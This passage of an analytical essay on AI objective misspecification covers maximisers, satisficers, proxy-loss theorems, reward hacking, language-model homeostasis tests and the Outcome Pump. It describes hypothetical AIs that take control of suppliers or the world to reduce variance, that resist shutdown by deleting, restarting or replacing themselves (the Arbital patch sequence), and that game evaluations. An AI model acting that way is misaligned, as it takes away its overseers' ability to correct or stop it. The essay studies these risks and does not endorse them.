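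A later commenter in an online forum accepts that the agent would fetch the milk first, but objects that it might then convert the earth into computing hardware to confirm that the milk had really arrived. On this view, the goal needs limits on both scale and time, such as milk within the next ten minutes or a million paperclips today. When the time is up, the agent has either succeeded or failed.

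Checking helps a maximiser only if the result could lead it to an action that raises its score. If the goal is to get milk "as soon as possible", an agent that discovers the milk never arrived can go back for more, and the sooner it finds out, the better. So the objection holds for an idealised maximiser for which extra effort has no downside, though it would presumably fetch a second quart long before rebuilding the planet. If the goal sets a ten-minute limit, checking after the limit is useless because no action can then raise the score.

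A deadline makes an agent's incentive to continue much smaller but doesn't remove it. An agent that can't rule out having hallucinated a million paperclips also can't rule out that its clock is fast and a minute remains, so it will still stop only if continuing carries some penalty. A timer that cuts the power would work whatever the agent believed, unless the agent had already disabled the timer in case it went off early.

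The forum reply also defends repeating goals, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the earth's resources for a recount might provoke human resistance or set off a geological disaster, either of which could stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, these dangers would be more likely than a remaining counting error, so the agent would leave the earth alone.

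This argument against recounting seems correct, but a repeating goal also gives the agent a stake in every future year. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the owner closes the factory for good. Over 50 years the agent can then expect about 39 successful years, so a safe way of preventing closure would be worth about 11 more. A recount that removes a one-in-a-thousand doubt is worth a thousandth of a year. Repetition therefore discourages excessive checking but gives the agent a much stronger reason to keep people from switching it off.

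### A modest target and the value of control

In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion without relying on false memories or faulty clocks. He imagines an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. It can build them conventionally, build them efficiently, invent new ways to build them, dominate the world's widget industry, or take over the world and devote the universe to widgets. An AI that maximises output would favour the fifth policy. An AI with a fixed but very high target, such as 10,000 widgets, might too, because reaching unusual values takes unusual control over the world.

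A target of 15 widgets looks different, since the conventional policy already meets it on average. Armstrong gives the AI the score $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number of widgets. Output varies by chance, and the expected score splits into two parts:

$$E\left[-(v-15)^2\right] = -\operatorname{var}(v) - \left(E[v]-15\right)^2.$$

The second part is zero if the AI makes 15 widgets on average. The first part is the variance, which measures how widely output varies around its average, and the AI gains by reducing it. Armstrong suggests that the AI might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could get in the way. The variance would then be unusually low, even though the number of widgets stays ordinary.

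The algebra is correct, and it explains why an AI with a modest goal could still want control. Whether the AI would try to take over the world depends on numbers that the argument doesn't specify. Suppose conventional production averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, so the variance is 4 and the expected score is $-4$. Buying a reliable supplier might halve the standard deviation and raise the score to $-1$. Perfect control would raise it to 0, so control can add at most 4 points, whereas an AI that maximises output has no such limit on what it can gain.

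Seizing control is also risky. If an attempted takeover has a 5% chance of ending with no widgets at all, its expected score is $-0.05 \times 15^2$, or $-11.25$, even if it otherwise works perfectly. Building widgets in the ordinary way scores better unless the chance of failure is below about 1.8%. So a modest target deters a weak system from taking over but offers less protection against one that is confident of success.

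Doing nothing may be risky too. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a rival AI, a company or a state with other goals might take over instead. If there is a 3% chance that a rival will close the factory, conventional production scores about $-10.6$, and a takeover becomes worthwhile if its chance of failure is below about 4.7%.

Gallow gives some support to the general idea. He draws an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asks which acts they would make rational. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, but only in the sense that the agent is more likely to make them than if it chose blindly from its options. He finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources.

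### Systems that settle for good enough

The cauldron machine is still a maximiser when its score can only be 0 or 1, because it looks for the plan most likely to succeed. A satisficer would instead accept any plan whose expected score reaches some threshold, such as 0.999, so it would not need to add more precautions to a plan with a 99.9% chance of success.

Armstrong has argued that the trouble with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of at least 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. The agent might press the button and do nothing else. It might also write an enormous work of fan fiction first, or turn itself into a maximiser that presses the button while pursuing other things. All of these plans pass the threshold. The threshold doesn't define a minimum or give the agent a reason to prefer it, although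 people imagine that a satisficer will do the minimum required.

Yudkowsky points out that flooding the room passes a threshold of 0.999 as easily as pouring in four buckets, so if any part of the system ranks plans by some other measure, that measure determines which plan is chosen. The colour of a label is settled the same way when the colours tie, but here the tied options include disasters. His example is a component that suggests plans while minimising its use of disk space. The shortest plan to store might be to leave the tap running.

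A satisficer needs a rule for searching as well as a threshold. It could consider ordinary plans first and take the first that is good enough. Quantilisers, which choose at random from the better ordinary options, use a similar idea. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) formally models how a satisficer searches. In this model, the agent's next action depends on whether it has reached its target range, whereas a maximiser's choice doesn't depend on whether it has yet attained the best option. If the satisfaction level is too high, the agent's exploration never settles down. A designer who responds to the cauldron problem by demanding near-perfect certainty could therefore bring back the endless effort that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

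### Language models with a level to maintain

All these arguments concern idealised agents. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a quantity near a target. They called this homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

In the simplest task, the model chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps, and its consumption raised a level that also changed at random. The random change ranged from -5 to +3, so the level tended to fall without consumption. The model gained one point for each unit it consumed, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points per unit of distance. Its input listed these rewards separately, along with the whole history of the run, and it had to answer with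 only a number.

Each model did ten runs, and both mostly kept the level near its target. A second task had two independent levels, each with its own target. Both models sometimes drove one level far above its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run GPT-4o mini managed well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until that level was 227 units too high. In another run it raised its consumption by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. The level ended 10,978 units above its target of 100.

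An ideal maximiser of these rewards would not have done this, because the 325 units earned 325 points while the penalty on that step was almost 110,000. The objective included the limit, and the model's losses were visible to it. The runaway cases are therefore evidence that a trained model may fail to stay within a limit even when the objective includes it. They are not examples of over-verification or of a system exploiting something its designers left out.

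A third task had two totals with no upper limits, but each total brought smaller rewards as it grew, and there was a penalty for letting them drift apart. At each step, the model could add ten units in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the first total from the eleventh step onwards, and finished with 1,076 against 154. An explicit hint about balancing improved performance, but some runs still failed, including one in which GPT-4o mini finished with totals of 125 and 1,105.

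It is hard to tell how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for patterns by hand and reported selected runs instead of overall failure rates. They offer several possible explanations, including that the models copied their own recent actions instead of returning to the instructions, and that training that adds different rewards together taught them to pursue one and neglect the other. Copying would fit the run in which consumption repeatedly rose by five units, but it doesn't explain why the same models could usually manage a single level with just as long a history to copy from.

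## When leaving features out makes the outcome worse

A feature that the objective leaves out can go to an extreme without hurting anyone. If customers dislike wasteful packaging and packaging costs money, a system that maximises paperclips will remove it, which saves money and pleases customers. Whether leaving out a feature does harm depends on how much the feature was worth and how far the system can reduce it. Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, because employers also reward some parts of a job and not others.

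### Teachers, builders and burger chains

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills in the tests. The opponents thought it would be better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus that rewarded only the measurable part of the job.

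Suppose the school can measure effort on tested skills exactly and can't measure effort on anything else. The best bonus per hour of tested teaching is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of one more hour of tested and untested teaching, respectively. $C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$ are second derivatives of the teacher's personal cost of effort, and each extra hour of tested teaching displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ hours of untested teaching.

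Suppose an hour of teaching is worth £10 when spent on tested skills and £8 when spent on untested ones. If drilling tested skills doesn't affect other teaching, the best bonus is £10 per hour of drilling. If each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus falls to £6, which is £10 minus half of £8. If it displaces an hour and a half, the best bonus is minus £2, so the school should discourage drilling. Drilling can also increase other teaching, because preparing one kind of lesson may make the other easier. The best bonus is then more than £10, because rewarding work on tested skills also helps the untested ones.

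In a more extreme example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder finds an hour of either kind of work equally hard, so any bonus for punctuality makes the builder put all their effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

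That proof assumes the builder is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and, having no preference about how to divide them, divides them as the homeowner asks. But an idealised maximiser without a score is indifferent between working well and not working at all. So the advice to drop the bonus doesn't apply to AI, but the explanation of how a bonus misdirects effort still does.

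Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same pattern in fast food. When they wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, so they had a very strong incentive to sell. Managers of company-owned restaurants did almost the same job but typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. They propose that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on commission would run the restaurant down.

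Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. Their system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If $w_i$ is what dimension $i$ is worth to the designer and $r_i$ is what the evaluation pays for it, the system behaves as if the dimension had the weight

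$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less effort than the designer would want, or at most the same amount, into dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover.

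Suppose a coding assistant should write code that passes tests and is readable. The two qualities matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, but the evaluation checks only the tests. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and all the other weights equal to 1, the assistant spends 80% of its effort on passing tests, while the designer would want 50%. Total quality is about 5% below its maximum. If only the evaluation drove the assistant, it would spend no effort on readability, and total quality would be about 29% below its maximum.

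Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, and it is under their assumptions. But they compare the system with a perfect division of effort. An assistant that neglects readability may still be far better than no assistant, so a designer can't use their result to determine whether deploying it makes things worse.

### Unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the outcome with the starting point. A person cares about $n$ features of the world, has a true utility $U(s)$ for each state $s$, and gives a robot a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only some of those features. As before, a state belongs to the feasible set $S$ if its cost $c(s)$ is at most zero and no feature $i$ is below its lower bound $b_i$. The functions $U$, $\tilde U$ and $c$ are continuous, and each strictly increases with every feature it depends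 on. Increasing any feature therefore raises both the true utility and the cost.

The robot starts from some state $s^{(0)}$ and moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy utility it can reach. The model assumes nothing else about its route.

**Theorem 1.** If the robot settles on a state $s^*$, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there.

The proof spends the slack, as the thin-wire factory did. If some unmentioned feature $k$ were above $b_k$ at $s^*$, the robot could lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ without changing its score, and use what it saved to raise some mentioned feature $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. The new state,

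$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

would be feasible and have a higher score, so the robot would not have settled on $s^*$. (The vector $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.)

This proof doesn't use true utility. As Neth notes, the theorem assumes that the proxy rises with each feature it includes, but it assumes nothing similar about true utility. The robot therefore strips away wasteful packaging for the same reason that it strips away a safety guard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the end state may not even be suboptimal.

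### A recommender system

The paper's main example is a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100:

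$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

This works as a cost only for values of zero or more, because squaring a negative number gives a positive one. We therefore set each feature's lower bound to zero. The best feasible state is then $(5,5,5,5)$, with a true utility of 20.

Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. Suppose the designers use revenue plus quality as the proxy. The best state on that measure is about $(7.07, 7.07, 0, 0)$, which has a true utility of 14.14. If the system started at $(4,4,4,4)$, which has a true utility of 16, running it makes the designers worse off.

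The decline isn't immediate, however. The starting state uses only 64 of the 100 units available, so the system can first raise revenue and quality for free. After that it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. Here is what happens if it lowers those two together:

| Diversity and well-being (each) | Revenue and quality (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (start) | 4.00 | 8.00 | 16.00 |
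| 4 | 5.83 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 12.81 | 18.81 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

After the first stage, the system is within 2% of the best possible result, so designers who checked on it then would probably conclude that they had chosen an excellent proxy. The last stage raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. By then revenue is at 7 and well-being is at 1, and a small increase in revenue uses seven times as much attention as an equal increase in well-being. Giving up a little well-being therefore adds only about a seventh as much revenue, but the system makes the trade because the proxy puts no value on well-being.

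Whether the outcome is worse depends on the starting point. A system that began at $(3,3,3,3)$, worth 12, would reach the same final state and leave everyone better off, even though that state has no diversity or well-being.

The example also assumes that well-being does nothing for revenue. If miserable users leave and stop clicking on ads, a real recommender would preserve some well-being to protect its advertising revenue. The model rules this out by assuming that every feature only uses up resources. It therefore fits left-out features that compete for a budget much better than those that affect the score through a chain of causes, such as the speed of a production line.

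### How bad it can get

In the recommender example, zero is the worst that can happen to well-being. Theorem 2 is about what happens when an unmentioned feature can go much lower. It relies on the set

$$\{\, s : c(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

being compact for every number $u$. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), puts the idea loosely: push the world too far in any direction and it becomes either infeasible or undesirable.

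**Theorem 2.** The compactness condition holds if and only if, for any level of true utility $u$, any proxy, and any feature the proxy omits, maximising the proxy brings true utility down to $u$ or below whenever that feature's lower bound is low enough.

To see why the forward direction holds, call a state decent if its true utility is at least $u$. By compactness, one of the feasible decent states has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound there, the robot can beat that score by lowering the feature further and using the freed resources to raise the features the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than every feasible decent state, so it can't be decent.

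In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, subject to the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, but the robot maximises happiness alone. When beauty can't fall below 0, the robot chooses about $(4.25, 0)$, so true utility is about 4.25. If beauty could fall to $-3$, happiness would rise to 4.31 and true utility would drop to 1.31. If beauty could fall to $-10$, happiness would be 4.32 and true utility about $-5.68$. Lowering beauty from 0 to $-10$ raises happiness by less than 0.08, but the robot would still do it because its objective leaves beauty out.

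Compactness fails when trades of this sort are always worthwhile. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. For each unit of $x$ the robot gives up, it gains a unit of $y$, which adds twice as much to true utility. If $x$ can't go below 0, the robot reaches $y = 5$ and a true utility of 10. If $x$ can fall to $-10$, it reaches $y = 15$ and a true utility of 20. Leaving $x$ out of the proxy is harmless here, however far $x$ falls.

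So the theorem depends on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, compactness follows if the utility each feature adds per unit of resource keeps falling towards zero as the feature grows. This reasonably describes many things people want, including money and entertainment.

The claim that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" is too strong. In any one world the lower bounds are fixed, and true utility can't fall below its value when every feature is at its lower bound. The damage is unlimited only across a series of hypothetical worlds whose lower bounds fall without limit.

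### How much the assumptions do

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, found the mathematics correct but wrote in a published report that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might think more was happening than really was. The reviewer paraphrased Theorem 1 as the claim that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in others, an optimal agent will go as far as possible in that direction. The reviewer's paraphrase of Theorem 2, which is close to a tautology, was that going arbitrarily far must eventually do arbitrary damage unless it is possible to go arbitrarily far without doing so.

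One reviewer wanted the theorems restated for linear utility and a convex set of feasible states, with pictures, and raised the paper's score to 7 when the authors agreed. The recommender example has linear utility and a convex feasible set. A second reviewer thought it obvious that an objective covering only some features could leave the user much worse off, and said the assumption that utility rises with every feature was unjustified.

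Redefining the feature partly answers the second complaint. People want a room at 20 degrees, not as hot as possible, but if the feature is closeness to 20 degrees, more is always better. However, more of the redefined feature doesn't always use more resources, since keeping a room close to 20 degrees costs money in January and may cost nothing in May. Theorem 1 needs the assumption that more of a feature uses more resources, but not the assumption about true utility, so the reviewers' doubts about costs are the most serious.

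Another reviewer objected that the model assumed an AI able to carry out arbitrary tasks, when real systems were built for narrow ones and would be for the foreseeable future. That objection was fair in 2020 but is much weaker now that companies sell general-purpose agents.

The first reviewer is right that the theorems mostly make an intuition precise, but they still help a designer decide what to check. If a neglected feature competes with the stated goal for money, time or attention, the designer should expect the maximiser to push that feature to its minimum, and should find out how bad that would be.

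### Balanced worlds

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deriving harm from it. Compactness is too weak, because a high lower bound can prevent the damage. In the happiness example, a robot that starts at $(2,2)$, a state worth 4, ends in a state worth 4.25, so maximising the proxy improves the outcome even though compactness holds.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. For such a function, every state has a utility of at least $u$ when $u$ is low enough. The set in the theorem then contains every state that satisfies the cost limit. That set is unbounded because the features can fall indefinitely, so it isn't compact.

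To see why this matters, Neth replaces the true utility $x + y$ with

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks all the states exactly as before, so the best state is still about $(3.32, 3.32)$ and the proxy still sends the robot to a corner. A robot that starts at $(3,3)$ still makes things worse. But compactness now fails, so Theorem 2 no longer promises harm in a case where nothing about anyone's choices has changed.

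Theorem 2 is meant to guarantee unlimited loss, which a bounded utility function can't produce. Most people would be satisfied to know whether the outcome gets worse at all. Neth offers two conditions for things getting worse, each comparing the end state with a different baseline.

**Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy pushes every unmentioned feature to its lower bound, so it can't lead to one of these states. The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance because every feature equals 5 in its best state.

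Neth supports the condition by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good bargain wouldn't leave everyone who was absent with nothing. The comparison is suggestive, but a feature has no claim to a fair share as a person does, and sometimes the best amount of a good thing is none. Neth gives such a case in a footnote. The limit is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \le 20$, neither feature can go below zero, and true utility is $x + 2y$. Raising $x$ uses up more of the limit per unit of utility than raising $y$ does, so the best state has $x = 0$, and a proxy that omits $x$ loses nothing.

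**Actual Balance** compares the end state with the status quo. It holds if some unmentioned feature $k$ is above its lower bound at the start, and the start is better than every feasible state in which $k$ is at its lower bound:

$$s^{(0)}_k > b_k \quad\text{and}\quad U(s^{(0)}) > U(s) \ \text{ for every } s \in S \text{ with } s_k = b_k.$$

Optimising the proxy eventually pushes $k$ to its lower bound, which makes things worse than before. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers published. Publishing many more papers could be worth a slight drop in their significance. But if the department already does some significant work, no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing all of it.

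Actual Balance is enough to guarantee harm, but harm can occur without it. The recommender that starts at $(4,4,4,4)$, a total of 16, doesn't satisfy it, because losing either diversity or well-being alone can improve the outcome. If one of them falls to zero, the other three features can each reach 5.77, for a total of 17.32. But optimising the actual proxy drives both to zero, and the total falls to 14.14. A weaker condition covers this case. It requires only that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned features are at their lower bounds, and the best such state is worth 14.14.

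Neth argues that the world plausibly starts out balanced by appealing to Chesterton's fence, the maxim that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. If people have been looking after a feature for years, it is probably above its minimum for a reason. This argument is strong for a well-run hospital but weak for a famine. Maximising a proxy is least risky where things are already bad, and in a famine even a crude proxy such as calories delivered could leave out a great deal and still bring a huge improvement.

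All of these results are about where the process ends, not how long it takes or whether true utility rises first, as in the table, or falls from the start.

### Measuring the loss

Neth turns the two baselines into two measures. If $s^*$ is the state that maximises the proxy, then

$$\ell_1 = \max_{s \in S} U(s) - U(s^*) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_2 = U(s^{(0)}) - U(s^*).$$

Ideal proxy loss is what people lose compared with the best feasible state. Actual proxy loss is what they lose compared with doing nothing, and it can't be larger than ideal proxy loss. For the recommender, ideal loss is 5.86 wherever it starts. Actual loss is 1.86 if it starts from $(4,4,4,4)$. If it starts from $(3,3,3,3)$, actual loss is $-2.14$, which means people are better off than if it had done nothing.

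These measures help designers decide whether to find out the true utility function, maximise the proxy or leave the system off. Suppose the surveys and expert panels needed to find out the true utility function would cost the equivalent of 7 units. That is more than the ideal loss, so maximising the proxy is better than paying for them. From $(3,3,3,3)$, the designers should maximise the proxy, which yields 14.14, compared with 13 for maximising true utility after costs and 12 for doing nothing. From $(4,4,4,4)$, they should leave the system off and keep their 16. If the surveys and panels cost only 3 units, paying for them would be best in both cases, because it would leave 17.

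The loss could be much larger in a world where more can go wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps true reward between $-1$ and 1, so it avoids Neth's complaint about unbounded utility. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The paper compares a baseline, roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI, with what happens when an extremely capable agent maximises an objective that carries no information about what people want.

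A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into whatever the network happened to score highly, and little that people value would be likely to survive. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between these two. They conclude that a capable enough agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

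They also acknowledge that most of the reward hacking in earlier literature was benign. The examples they cite for this date from 2015 to 2019, when systems mostly played games or moved simulated bodies. They attribute catastrophe to competence that those systems lacked, so the benign record is only weak evidence against their argument, though it doesn't support it either.

### Naming every feature with the wrong weights

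A proxy can also cause these losses when it includes every feature people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with each of these features but trade them off at different rates than people do. They prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, maximising some such proxy can lead to any state in which no feature can increase unless another falls, including the worst of these states.

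In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that give weight to both still result in as many meals as possible and no customer satisfaction.

The same can happen with the recommender. Suppose the proxy includes all four features but gives revenue a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 each. The system ends with almost 10 units of revenue and about 0.1 of each of the others, for a true utility of 10.3. This is worse than the 14.14 from the proxy that left out diversity and well-being.

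But this theorem shows only that bad proxies of this kind exist. Cross and colleagues say that it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. Theorem 1, by contrast, applies to every proxy that leaves a feature out.

### A dilemma for decision theory

Neth thinks the problem applies well beyond AI. Decision theory advises people to maximise a utility function, but they first have to choose one. A function sensitive to everything that matters might capture what they value, but nobody can write it down. People can easily specify something narrower, such as income or the number of lives saved, but this is a proxy, and maximising it will eventually do harm if the world is balanced in the ways described above. Neth applies this argument to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation, because both rely on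 metrics that he regards as proxies.

The dilemma is most serious when a powerful search covers a huge range of options. If a family compares three flats by rent alone, people already live in all three, so the features the family ignores are unlikely to be extremely bad. Neth partly allows for this, granting that maximising a proxy may improve things in the short run and that using one may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard. Neth, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also discusses remedies, such as changing the proxy as conditions change.

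The axioms of decision theory allow any utility function. Neth points out that anyone who maximises a proxy obeys them too, so obeying them doesn't show whether someone is maximising a harmful proxy or the utility function the proxy stands in for. This answers a decision theorist who might say that nobody has to write down a utility function, because anyone whose preferences obey the axioms already chooses as if maximising one.

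A decision theorist could add that an AI system should obey the axioms and also learn what people prefer. Neth doubts that this is any easier than building a good proxy. Under suitable assumptions, the representation theorems make learning someone's preferences equivalent to learning their utility function, which nobody could write down.

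## Whether a more complete objective would solve the problem

A designer who finds that an objective has left out something important will usually add it. Dantzig did this with his diet, limiting the bouillon cubes and then the bran. The worst result of a bad diet was an unpleasant breakfast, so he could correct each mistake after finding it. Fixing omissions this way works less well when the first mistake is fatal, or when there are more possible mistakes than anyone can list.

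### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, explores this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind and no motives, just a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until some specified outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if an outcome $o$ has an ordinary probability $p(o)$ and a reset probability $r(o)$, its probability once the resetting stops is proportional to

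$$p(o)\,(1 - r(o)).$$

In the story, the user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't fetch her. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders and has the pump select the rest of the body attached to them. The user then makes a reset less likely the farther the mother is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which quickly increases the distance.

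The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, the pump will almost certainly reset, which should rule out outcomes the user would hate. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. The button was never pressed, so it doesn't trigger a reset, even though the user would have hated this outcome.

Suppose the user had added a patch that resets time whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. That rules out the explosion, but the mother now falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then imagines a longer wish with more exceptions. It forbids getting her out by crumbling the walls until there is no building to be inside, or by waiting until the fire has burned out and a rescue worker can carry out her body.

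A human rescuer wouldn't need any of these instructions, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the original wish sounds so much safer than it is. People check a wish against the plans they would consider themselves, and they have already ruled out the terrible ones without noticing.

### Why the next plan resembles the banned one

A ban removes some plans from a maximiser's ranking and leaves the rest in the same order. The mother's survival played no part in ranking the explosion first or in determining which plan came next. If only one in a hundred of the high-ranking plans is acceptable, and the acceptable ones are scattered randomly among them, the designer will have to ban 99 plans on average before an acceptable one reaches the top.

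Even when one ban removes thousands of plans, the best plan left is often similar to the previous best, because similar plans tend to have similar scores. If the score varies smoothly and the ban covers its peak, the best remaining plan usually lies at the edge of the ban. An owner who rules out wire thinner than 0.8 mm therefore gets wire of exactly 0.8 mm. Likewise, if the patch resets time when debris fills more than 10,000 cubic metres, it permits an explosion that fills 9,999.

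AI safety researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Patch resistance* illustrates it with a designer who wants an AI to have a working shutdown function:

1. The AI deletes the function, because it can achieve more if nobody can turn it off.
2. The designer adds a large penalty for deleting or blocking the function. The AI writes a new function that restarts it after the shutdown is complete.
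3. The designer adds a penalty for operating after a shutdown. The AI builds a separate agent that pursues its goals while it is off.

The AI complies with every patch here, but each patch blocks only one way of avoiding shutdown, and the AI still has a reason to avoid it.

Arbital gives another sequence in which the problem is an overly simple goal. A designer who wants an AI to make people happy gives it the goal of making them smile, and the AI proposes holding their lips in place with metal pins. The designer changes the goal to producing the brain states that usually cause smiles, and the AI proposes heroin. When the designer bans artificial drugs, the AI proposes genetically modifying people so that their bodies produce opiates. When the designer insists that happiness come from the events that naturally cause it, the AI proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. Each goal describes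 ordinary happy people fairly well, but the outcome that scores highest on it is not ordinary happiness.

Some patches are much better than others. The ban on explosions didn't prevent the fall from the window because it ruled out one way of killing the mother rather than her death. Requiring her to be breathing at the end would have excluded both deaths. It would still have allowed terrible burns, so the user would have to mention her health too, and then her state of mind, since being seized by a monster is worse than walking out with a firefighter. Yudkowsky adds things other than the mother, such as the family dog and every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

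For most devices this is an exaggeration. The fugue is in danger only if destroying every copy would help get the mother out, and few devices could find a plan in which it did. Yudkowsky allows for this by exempting genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A more capable device has more plans to choose from, so more of the things people care about can affect its score. Similarly, according to Arbital, if designers patch an AI system until it behaves well, the patches will probably fail when the system becomes much more capable.

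### When the pump would save her

Some readers think the story is wrong about how its device would behave. A pump that resets until a condition holds draws from ordinary events, and firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out.

Suppose that within twenty minutes there is a 30% chance that firefighters will carry the mother out alive, a 10% chance that they will carry out her body, and a one in 100,000 chance that an explosion will throw her out. Otherwise she will still be inside. If the pump resets whenever she is still inside after twenty minutes, and only then, the other outcomes keep their relative odds. Her chance of a live rescue rises from 30% to 75%, and the chance that an explosion throws her out rises to about 0.0025%. Also requiring her to be breathing would make a live rescue almost certain. Patches work well on this version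 of the pump because it doesn't maximise distance, and ruling out one outcome makes all the others more likely in proportion.

The result changes if the user keeps rewarding extra distance. Suppose firefighters would leave her 50 metres from the centre of the building and an explosion would throw her 100 metres. Ordinarily, a live rescue is 30,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the chance of keeping a future rises fivefold with every ten metres, the extra 50 metres multiply the explosion's relative odds by $5^5$, or 3,125, and rescue is still nearly ten times as likely. If the chance rises tenfold, they multiply those odds by 100,000, and the explosion becomes more than three times as likely as rescue.

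In the story, the chance of a reset falls with distance, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how quickly, so either result is possible. In his earlier example of a machine that spits out money, the pump keeps a $100 payment ten times as often as a $10 payment. If distance followed the same proportional rule, the pump would favour the explosion by a factor of only two, and the mother would probably live.

The time limit also matters. If the user demands that she be 100 metres away within five seconds, no firefighter can get her there in time, and nearly all the remaining futures are gruesome. So the objection succeeds when an acceptable outcome is already a common way of meeting the condition and the user doesn't strongly reward going further. Quantilisers rely on the same idea. It helps less when the user wants a result that rarely happens without help, and getting such results is presumably the main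 reason to have an Outcome Pump.

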